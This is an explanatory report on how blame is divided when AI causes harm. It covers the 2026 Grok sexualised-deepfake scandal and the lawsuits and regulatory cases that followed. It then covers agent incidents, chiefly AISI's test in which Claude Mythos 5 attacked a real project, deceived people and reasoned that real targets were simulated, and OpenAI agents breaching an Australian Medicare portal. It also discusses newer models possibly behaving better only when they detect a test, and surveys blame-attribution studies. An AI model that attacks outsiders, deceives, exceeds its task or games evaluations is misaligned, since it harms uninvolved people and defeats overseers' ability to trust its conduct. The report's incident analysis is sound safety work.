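The newsletter had made the same criticism of earlier cases in *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* (2025), which observed that no newspaper would print the headline "Toyota Camry apologizes for crash". The Wall Street Journal had told subscribers that ChatGPT showed "a stunning moment of self reflection" about feeding a man's delusions, but ChatGPT was responding to his mother's request to "please self-report what went wrong". The newsletter also criticised journalists in 2023 for writing about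 Sydney's feelings instead of asking how Microsoft had tested Bing Chat.

Some critics fell into the same habit. Ars Technica's article of 2 January explained that a user had requested the apology, but its first sentence said Grok had "admitted" to generating the images. The Present Age accused xAI of blaming "lapses in safeguards" whenever there was a scandal, although in this case those words came from Grok. These slips support the argument that chatbot text is easily mistaken for a company's statement, and they make it harder to call every reporter who made that mistake negligent.

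Journalists had some reason to think Grok's apology was official. Grok's account carries xAI's brand and posts on a platform that Musk owns. Six months earlier, in July 2025, xAI had used the same account to publish its own apology for the posts praising Hitler. NBC's headline then was "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts", which The Present Age also criticised, although that apology did come from the company. xAI contributed to the confusion by mixing its own announcements with automated replies, and it may have to answer for both, as Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot.

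Naming the product can also be harmless shorthand. "Grok generated sexualised images" is accurate and doesn't clear xAI, just as "Boeing 737 crashes" doesn't clear Boeing. "Grok apologised" is different, because apologising means accepting fault, and nobody with the authority to do that for xAI had apologised. Reporters could have discovered this by reading the prompt further up the thread. Readers in 2016 could see in the same way that users had dictated many of Tay's worst tweets.

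Neither Techdirt nor The Present Age measured whether the headlines led readers to blame xAI less. Experiments on chatbot apologies could test that. Some coverage did blame the company. Techdirt's favourite headline came from the Financial Times, which called X "the deepfake porn site formerly known as Twitter".

### X blames the people who typed the requests

X's safety team gave the company's first official response on Saturday 3 January. The team warned that people who got Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as those who upload it (quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The response contained no apology for what Grok could do and no plan to change it, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

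Musk gave the same warning in reply to a supporter who had compared Grok to a pen. On this view, people should blame the writer for an offensive sentence, because a pen doesn't choose what is written.

The comparison is right that the users were guilty. They chose the victims and typed the requests, many of them in public under their own accounts. The law increasingly treats the request itself as wrong. In Britain, creating such an image of someone without their consent, or asking for one, became an offence on 6 February 2026, according to the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026).

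But unlike a pen, Grok could refuse requests, and it already refused some. Competitors' products showed that xAI could have made it refuse more. After X had announced its restrictions, Reuters reporters gave chatbots photographs of people and described fictional scenarios in which those people had not consented to any changes. Meta's Llama declined, replying that sharing such content "is not okay". Grok altered a man's photograph after a reporter had described him as a shy colleague who would hate the result, according to the story carried by the Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

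Unlike a pen, Grok also published the pictures, posting them where the women in them and everyone else reading the thread could see them. In The Verge's test, Spicy Mode had also added things the user did not ask for, which a pen cannot do.

xAI took its argument about users to court in July. It sued a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first case that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI alleged that the man, whom police had arrested earlier in the year on related charges, had engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards. It asked for damages and a permanent injunction.

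If the allegation is true, he deserves the blame xAI gives him. But his case explains little of what happened in January. Microsoft could point to organised attackers when it blamed users for Tay, whereas most people using Grok in January needed only a few plain words to get the images they wanted.

### The restrictions by date

X and xAI acted against users and restricted the image feature.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | What it changed |
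|---|---|---|
| 3 January | X threatened to suspend users who prompted illegal content and warned of legal consequences | Nothing in Grok |
| 8 January | X limited Grok's image creation to people who paid for certain premium features | Who could use the generator |
| By 15 January | X said nobody could prompt Grok's X account for images of real people in revealing clothing | What the account would produce |
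| By 16 January | X said it would stop the "undressing" of real people where this is illegal | What Grok would produce in some countries |
| 14 July | xAI sued a user | Nothing in Grok |

The first measure matched X's stated cause, since it punished the people X blamed. Limiting the feature to paying users matched it only partly. Payment makes people easier to identify, but paying users could still use the generator to undress people in images. The limit did significantly reduce the number of images, according to The New York Times, which shows that much of the output depended on a setting X controlled.

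The mid-January blocks fit a different explanation, that Grok had been producing pictures it should have refused. X never said so. It announced the change with a statement of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and did not explain why Grok had fulfilled the requests until then.

IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that X also tied part of the block to local law. This fits the company's description of the problem as illegal use, but it makes less sense if the problem is the harm to the person in the picture, which doesn't depend on where the user lives.

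The New York Times found that Grok's account largely ignored such requests after the second block, but Reuters still got sexualised images from Grok in its own tests. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. Pictures made before the January blocks could have stayed up, so this finding alone does not show that the blocks failed.

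X did not announce that it had withdrawn Aurora, rolled it back or replaced it in response to the scandal. A model restricted in this way can still produce the images if someone gets around the restriction or the company relaxes it.

### Whom the official cases name

Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. They did so without deciding whether xAI, X or the users were at fault, whereas those bringing the longer cases had to name someone. In Brazil, the legislator Erika Hilton asked the authorities to suspend Grok nationwide.

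| Case | Named party | What it has ordered or could order |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | xAI | A letter of 16 January demanded that xAI immediately stop the creation and distribution of the images |
| Ofcom, Britain | X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X | Nothing yet; a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| Information Commissioner's Office, Britain | X and xAI | An investigation, announced on 3 February |
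| European Commission | X | Nothing yet; the investigation opened on 26 January |
| Jess Asato, High Court in London | xAI | The claimant wants xAI to delete images and add permanent safeguards |
| Virginia | SpaceX, X and xAI | The state wants up to $2,500 per violation |

California's Attorney General blamed the developer, xAI. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) treats both the creation and the distribution of the images as the company's conduct. The letter was a prosecutor's demand, not a court order.

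Ofcom chose to investigate X because of a gap in the law. The Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography and services where users share content with each other. If a user has Grok alter a photograph on X, others can see the result, and Ofcom can investigate whether X assessed that risk and removed illegal pictures quickly. The Act's rules on illegal content generally don't apply when somebody makes the same picture alone in the separate Grok app. Ofcom said in February that it therefore could not investigate the standalone service for creating illegal images, although it was considering a case against xAI over age checks for pornography.

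The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, could name both X and xAI. It is asking whether they used people's personal data lawfully and built in safeguards, so it can examine how xAI developed Grok as well as how X deployed it.

Ofcom narrowed its case on 14 October. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it had found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X under certain conditions, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, without making a finding. Ofcom is still investigating whether X protected people from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It has not issued even a provisional decision, and it promised another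 update before the end of the year.

The European case depends on what X did before it launched the feature. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether it sent the Commission a report on those risks beforehand, as the Act requires for changes with a critical impact. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way.

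If she is right, blaming users would be a weak defence in the Commission's case, because the law requires platforms to plan for users who misbehave. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) explains that the Commission's €120 million fine on X in late 2025 was for other matters, including the platform's blue checkmarks. The Commission had still not decided this case on 3 December 2026. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if the Commission doesn't enforce the ones it has.

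French officials widened an existing investigation to cover Grok's images. Prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde article from March that Vergnolle cites. This suspicion is much more serious than an accusation of carelessness, because it would mean Musk wanted the scandal.

Private claimants have mostly blamed the developer. Asato, a Labour MP who had campaigned against AI pornography, alleges that Grok generated sexualised images and an abusive video of her. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents her claim as a test of whether a developer is liable for what its users generate, and *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes it as a test of how British privacy law applies to AI. By July she was asking the court to compel xAI to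 build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Such an order would change Grok for everyone, which suing individual users could not do.

American plaintiffs have focused more on how xAI built Grok. Vergnolle cites a complaint that accuses the company of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails", and a separate accusation that it trained a model on child sexual abuse material. If a court accepted the second claim, restricting what users can type would not be enough, because part of the fault would lie in the model's training.

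### After the merger with SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. By November the AI business was called SpaceXSI, according to Huo's *Virginia, Oregon sue Elon Musk's SpaceXSI over deepfake nonconsensual sexual images* (2026). Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026) gives the full name as SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp.

The merger added a possible defendant without removing the old ones. Ofcom's case page still named X Internet Unlimited Company in October, because the duties Ofcom is investigating belong to the company that provides X. Asato was still suing xAI that month. Virginia sued SpaceX, X and xAI on 23 November (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). Oregon sued the same day. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc,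 2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over the images.

Both states blame decisions inside the companies. They argue that Musk's businesses disregarded safety while building and releasing Grok, as OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reported. They also accuse the company of profiting from the feature, according to Claims Journal. Virginia is suing under its consumer protection law and alleges that the companies misled millions of Virginians about Grok's safeguards. Because that claim concerns what the companies told the public, it doesn't require a court to decide whether the user or the generator "made" a picture.

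SpaceX answered much as X had in January. According to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026), it said that people who generated prohibited content had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively" to bypass its safeguards, and that it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police. This may describe some users, but not those who typed "put her in a bikini" in January and got a picture.

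The suits are less than two weeks old, and no court has decided whether SpaceX is liable for what xAI did before the acquisition. A parent company is not automatically liable for a subsidiary's conduct, so the states may have to show that SpaceX assumed xAI's liabilities or took part in the wrongdoing. They may not need to show this if they can win against X and the AI business directly.

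## 2026: Developers set a misbehaving model beside its better-behaved successor

Agents can run code, log in to websites and contact strangers, so their mistakes can harm people who have never used them. After several such incidents in 2026, developers began publishing reports that named the model involved and compared it with later ones.

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Anthropic and AISI each studied the incident and found that newer Claude models attacked far less often. AISI could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising a test. OpenAI disclosed incidents of its own, including a breach of an Australian Medicare portal. Australia's prime minister criticised the company for that breach.

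### What AISI blamed on itself

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by seven models. AISI, which evaluates advanced AI systems for the British government, found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The attack on the software project failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

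Nobody could blame trolls or customers this time, because AISI had given the agents their instructions. It wrote that Mythos 5 had pursued its task persistently and had deceived people without being told to. But it also reported that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure the most the models could do. Some of its instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution, and it had no purpose-built real-time monitoring. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

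Peter Lee had taken responsibility only for failing to foresee the attack on Tay. AISI went further and accepted that its choices had helped make the behaviour possible. But it did not think the faulty instructions fully explained it, because the agent had behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions.

Some journalists focused on the agent. The Record wrote that it had acted "all without human instruction", and Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* appeared under the headline "AI agents went 'rogue' again". Nobody told Mythos 5 to attack real people, but the word "rogue" suggests an escape, and AISI had opened the connection itself.

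### Two explanations of Mythos 5's conduct

Anthropic's first response also focused on testing. The company said the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to evaluate agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By 31 August it was blaming the model as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three from the company's own testing to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

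On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the July incident. Together with their earlier statements, these divide the responsibility as follows.

| Possible cause | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Probable motivated reasoning, and actions that contradicted its own answers | Severe dishonesty, and going beyond the task |
| The test set-up | Open internet access, disabled filters and some faulty instructions | The same conditions, with faulty instructions that made success by permitted means "very difficult, if not impossible" |
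| The people in charge | AISI had not reconsidered internet access in time or built live monitoring | Security had failed, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misconduct this severe |

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. During long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it whether continuing would harm someone.

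As the researchers added clarifications, Mythos 5 more often answered that the attack would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

Its arguments were biased too. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the target was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that it was simulated. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the year 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. AISI therefore suspects motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. Järviniemi and colleagues think training may have rewarded such reasoning, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm it.

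Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reaches a similar view of the model using a different method. The company replayed the incident many times without a real internet connection. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. The figure fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, Mythos 5 had what Anthropic calls a kind of "momentum" and stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% when edits made it clear that real developers were involved.

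The two sets of results are compatible, because AISI added its clarifications when the model was about to act, while Anthropic's large reduction came from changes made earlier. A warning may work before an agent has committed to a plan but do little afterwards.

Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen such deception aimed at real people, either in earlier incidents or in internal tests. It was slightly more lenient about Mythos 5's disregard for the limits of the task, because the model had tried permitted methods first.

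Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so a fault in the model is Anthropic's fault too. This language could still seem to clear the company, much as David Gunkel thought Microsoft had left Tay to take the blame for its own hate speech. Anthropic also had some warning. In the Mythos 5 system card, it rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of its earlier Claude Opus 4.8, but noted that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

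Anthropic had already corrected its account of the incidents in its own tests. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Reporters had made a similar mistake with Grok's apology. In an experiment that illustrated the problem, Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from one incident, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

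### Lower rates in newer Claude models

AISI also ran each of eight models through 100 simulated exercises, repeating each exercise several times. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model tried to complete an attack on somebody outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
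| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Three newer models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did far better than Mythos 5. The result for Mythos 5.1 corresponds to one attempt in 300 runs. Newer models also did better when Anthropic replayed the July incident, beginning the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed the least biased reasoning of its production models on a new test.

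The size of the improvement depends a lot on the test. In September Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents as an exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Those results still give customers good reason to worry about Mythos 5.1, though someone who saw only AISI's figures might conclude that it had almost lost the tendency.

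Newer models aren't always safer. Mythos 5 did much worse than the older Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low because its long reasoning often ran out of space before the exercise ended. OpenAI's models got worse with each release in the table. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was usually a practical obstacle. More capable models can overcome more obstacles, so a tendency that looks harmless now may become dangerous in a later model.

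Despite these limits, such comparisons give outsiders more information than they had in 2025. xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report, and OpenAI published no side-by-side test of the GPT-4o version it withdrew and the one it restored.

### Better behaviour or better detection of tests

The newer Claude models also wrote more often that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model stays within the limits people set for it. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of its runs in AISI's simulations. If signs of a test cause a model to behave well, a good score may not predict how it will behave in ordinary use.

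An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test and attacks 60% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, its overall attack rate will be about 59%. If its successor has the same tendencies but suspects a test in 95% of runs, the successor's rate will be 3%. The successor would score much better, but people whose projects it might attack outside a test would be no safer.

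XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) identifies the cause of the newer model's improvement as the main disagreement between the October studies. Anthropic suggests that better training contributed, while AISI says it can't rule out that the model recognized it was being tested, and both could be right.

Anthropic has some evidence for its view. It found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had not used in training. In AISI's simulations, the newer Claude models' stated reasons for not attacking were also mainly harm or the limits of the exercise. But a model might produce the same reasons if it detected signs of an alignment test, so they aren't conclusive evidence.

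Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, in which case its 32% attack rate could overstate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously, because Mythos 5 had wrongly described real people as simulated.

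A similar doubt applies to Anthropic's recreation of its own incident. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in it only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. The fall from roughly 80% to roughly 30% is encouraging, but it is unclear how much of it would carry over to a customer's computer.

Independent testing before release would help a little, although AISI's simulations have the same problem. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic did not give AISI early access to Mythos 5.1. AISI's results for that model came later, in the October study.

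Anthropic did not announce that it was withdrawing Mythos 5 over the incident. It paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations, tightened its monitoring and added a test with no permitted solution. AISI promised to run such exercises without internet access until it had stronger controls. These changes address the faults that both organisations found in the test set-up. A remedy for the fault in the model is harder to identify, because Anthropic's evidence of improvement comes from training other models. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, which makes its safeguards less dependent on whether that fault has been fixed.

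### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

OpenAI also began to publish reports on its agents in 2026. By September these included notices about three incidents and nine further reports of misaligned behaviour. In one incident, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack the day after it began working with Hugging Face on the case.

OpenAI was slower to discuss an incident involving a German wiki, confirming it only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that staff had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

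OpenAI attributed the wiki incident to misalignment, meaning the system had failed to do what people intended. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications, but that misalignment had now begun to affect the outside world in new ways. This partly explains the slow disclosure. Blaming misalignment explains little about the cause, however, because the term describes the model's failure. Unlike AISI's account of its own test, it does not identify who gave the agents internet access or who should have been watching them.

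In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files. According to Kanchwala (2026) in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*, OpenAI said the files contained aggregate data and file names but no patient records. The company told the government about the breach on 10 September.

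Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI, saying it had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also described the hack in a speech to the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays by the government as well.

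OpenAI did not announce that it was withdrawing any model over the breach. Anthropic pointed to a better-behaved successor, but OpenAI could not easily have done the same. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published in September 2026, had found that the new model attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Even a safer model would not have addressed Albanese's complaint that his government did not hear until September about a breach in June.

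## What studies found about whom people blame

When AI is involved in a harm, people in experiments and interviews usually blame several parties, and how they divide the blame depends on what they read. They blame a user who orders the harm more than the AI that carries it out. If the AI chooses the harmful method itself, they blame it more than the user but less than a developer that skimped on testing. None of five studies published between 2023 and 2026 tested whether replacing the offending model changes how people divide the blame.

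Earlier studies disagreed about whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Bertram Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that people blamed robots more than humans for failing to make the utilitarian choice in a moral dilemma, such as sacrificing one person to save several. In 2021 Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same farming decision. Carro and Lagnado, who review this work, also cite a 2024 study by Minjoo Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable. That result would support David Gunkel's worry that treating the chatbot Tay as the culprit lets people avoid blame.

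### Blaming the machine along with its maker

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three experiments with 1,153 people in the United States. In the first, a technology firm's AI system rejected a job applicant called Taylor, and participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and its user deserved. "User" meant the organisation that deployed the AI. For Bing Chat, that corresponds to Microsoft, which built the chatbot on OpenAI's model, not the people who typed messages to it.

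Participants who read that the AI had rejected Taylor because she was a woman blamed the developer and the firm more than other participants did, but blamed the AI about as much. Participants also thought the developer and the firm had a greater duty than the AI to make sure the decision was correct, with average ratings of 4.1 for the developer, 4.0 for the firm and 2.7 for the AI.

In the other two experiments, a hospital's AI classified a seriously ill patient as non-urgent, and the patient either received medication after a long wait or died. A death increased blame of the hospital most, while a discriminatory reason for the decision increased blame of the developer most. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, since the developer shapes how the system decides and the hospital chooses where to use it. If they are right, OpenAI and xAI could expect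 both kinds of blame, because each developed and deployed its own chatbot.

The researchers also asked participants to explain how much they had blamed the AI, and sorted 993 of the explanations by what people emphasised. They then estimated how each emphasis related to the blame ratings, allowing for differences between the stories.

| What the participant emphasised | Blame of the AI | Blame of the developer | Blame of the deploying organisation |
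|---|---|---|---|
| The machine made the decision or was at fault | +1.77 | +0.33 | −0.04 |
| A machine cannot be blamed | −1.36 | −0.29 | +0.02 |
| People had programmed the machine | −1.02 | +0.51 | +0.13 |
| People should have supervised the machine, or its user was at fault | +0.10 | −0.36 | +0.45 |

People who emphasised the machine's role blamed its developer about a third of a point more. To explain this, Lima and colleagues suggest that some participants may treat an AI and its developer as the same thing, while others may hold a developer responsible for its AI as they would hold an employer responsible for an employee. In either case, someone who says "Tay is racist" could also be blaming Microsoft.

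This is weak evidence that blaming a chatbot never protects its maker. The researchers did not assign anyone to emphasise the machine, and a person who is quick to blame may give everyone higher ratings. Emphasising programming was associated with an even larger increase in blame for the developer, of half a point. In a simpler analysis of the same experiments, participants who mentioned neither the developer nor the deployer blamed the AI more and the human parties somewhat less. Attention to the machine may therefore reduce the company's blame somewhat if it replaces attention to the people who built it.

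Participants' beliefs about machines mattered much more to how they blamed the AI than the details of the story did. The statistical model accounted for about 44% of the variation in blame of the AI when it included the explanations, but only 3% when it didn't. So two readers could agree on every fact about Grok's posts and still disagree about blaming Grok, if only one of them thinks software can deserve blame.

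In the third experiment, Lima and colleagues told some participants that the AI had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer, but this barely changed how much control they thought the developer had. So Microsoft's first comment on Tay, that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns", might have done little to distance the company from the tweets.

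### Accidents, designs and careless users

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that whom participants blamed depended on the kind of misbehaviour. The researchers interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, and showed them 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. They asked participants who was responsible for the manipulation.

In one scenario, the chatbot claimed to be a licensed mental health counsellor. Twenty-two participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user, while two blamed nobody. In another, the chatbot supplied a list of academic references, and participants suspected it had made some of them up. Thirteen held the model responsible, 11 the company and two the user.

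Shi and colleagues report that participants who saw a chatbot's reply as deliberately deceptive often blamed the company's design choices, while those who saw it as normal more often blamed the model or the user. A chatbot's false claim to hold a licence looks like something the company designed, even if nobody there intended it, whereas a made-up reference looks like a malfunction. Companies therefore have an incentive to present failures as accidents, as xAI did in July 2025 when it said that a code update had restored old instructions.

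Two of the scenarios resemble GPT-4o's behaviour in April 2025. In one, the chatbot flattered a user who had asked it to estimate their IQ. Half of the participants did not recognise this as manipulation, and six held the user responsible. One of the six said users "just blindly trust" the chatbot. In the other scenario, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant found the praise "heart-warming" at first, but felt deceived after reading the more responsible reply.

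That change of mind may help explain why OpenAI's trial users liked an update that later caused alarm. Someone who sees only the flattering answer has nothing to compare it with. But the interviews can't show how common the reaction was. Many participants were also studying computing or design, so their judgments may differ from the general public's.

For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people with more varied jobs and education. They read seven invented ChatGPT conversations in which, for example, the AI insulted someone having a bad day or recommended a hotel inside a volcano. For every conversation, some participants blamed the user. One wondered why anybody would "continue to fight with this AI" when they could walk away. The same could be asked of the user who argued with Bing about what year it was. Participants with more AI experience often complained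 that the user had written a poor prompt.

Others blamed the programmer, and one participant said that an AI's dishonesty "would come from whoever programmed it". But participants blamed users and programmers least when the AI told someone to write a paper without logic or structure. Twenty-five of the 28 called this bad behaviour, and some thought the AI was broken or hacked. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that people often blame the model when an answer looks like a malfunction.

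In another conversation, the AI revealed that it had been using a person's chats to improve itself and make more money. Only six participants called this bad. Most had mixed feelings, and five of those thought the person should have known better. Banks does not count how many participants blamed each party, so the interviews show common reasons for blaming users but not whether participants blamed users more than companies.

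In the conversation closest to the agent incidents of 2026, an AI bypassed its user and sent military advice to senior officers. Twenty participants called this bad behaviour, mostly because the AI had acted without permission. Five had mixed views, generally because they thought it was trying to keep people safe. People may therefore judge an agent partly by what they think it was trying to do, and AISI and Anthropic found it hard to establish what Mythos 5 was trying to do.

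### Apologies from a chatbot that few hold responsible

After Grok's letter about its image of two young girls, critics complained that journalists had mistaken a chatbot's words for a company's apology. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) tested which chatbot apologies people prefer. Their 162 participants read conversations in which a chatbot gave a woman stereotyped career advice, invented a research paper or got the time of a booking wrong, then chose the apology they preferred from each pair. One type was only "I'm sorry", another explained the cause of the mistake, and a third acknowledged how the mistake might have affected the person.

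Participants generally preferred an explanation, although after the stereotyped advice they preferred the chatbot to acknowledge the harm. Yet few thought chatbots were responsible for their actions. On average, participants rated chatbots' control and responsibility at about 2.5 on a seven-point scale. To explain their ratings, 39% said a chatbot is just code that does what people program it to do, 31% pointed to the humans behind it, and 30% said a machine without consciousness can't be held accountable.

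The humans in the second group included developers and users, so the study doesn't measure how many people would blame a company. It suggests that people can value an apology from something they don't consider responsible. Grok's letter may have been more persuasive because it included a brief explanation, a "failure in safeguards".

Ashktorab and colleagues also describe the philosopher Nick Smith's view that someone making a full apology must have the standing to accept blame, which a bystander lacks, and must commit to doing better. Grok's letter, which did not come from xAI, meets neither condition. Participants in the experiment had less reason to notice this problem, because the chatbot corrected its own mistake in the same message. The study measured which apology people liked, not whom they blamed afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the headlines about Grok's apology protected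 xAI from blame.

### Who chose the harmful method

In experiments published in March 2026, Carro and Lagnado measured how blame shifts when the facts change. In their basic story, a user asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and it hacks hundreds of bank accounts without being told to. British and American participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses, how blameworthy it was and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each party.

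The researchers then changed who chose the goal and the method, reversed the roles of Brown and the AI, and added the AI's developer. These are the average blame ratings.

| Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
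| The AI orders Brown to hack the bank | 87 | 57 | Not in the story |
| The AI asks for money, and Brown decides to hack | 94 | 26 | Not in the story |
| Brown orders the hack, and the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The AI decides to hack, and the developer had not tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Brown's rating was 37 points lower when the AI chose to hack than when he ordered the hack, and the AI's rating was 27 points higher. Letting the AI also choose the goal made almost no further difference. Participants seem to have cared mainly about who decided to commit the crime.

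They also judged humans more severely than the AI for the same conduct. Brown got 94 for deciding to hack the bank, while the AI got 74. Brown got 50 for making only the vague request for money, and the AI got 26. Carro and Lagnado suspect that people see humans as freer to refuse an instruction or to think of the crime themselves.

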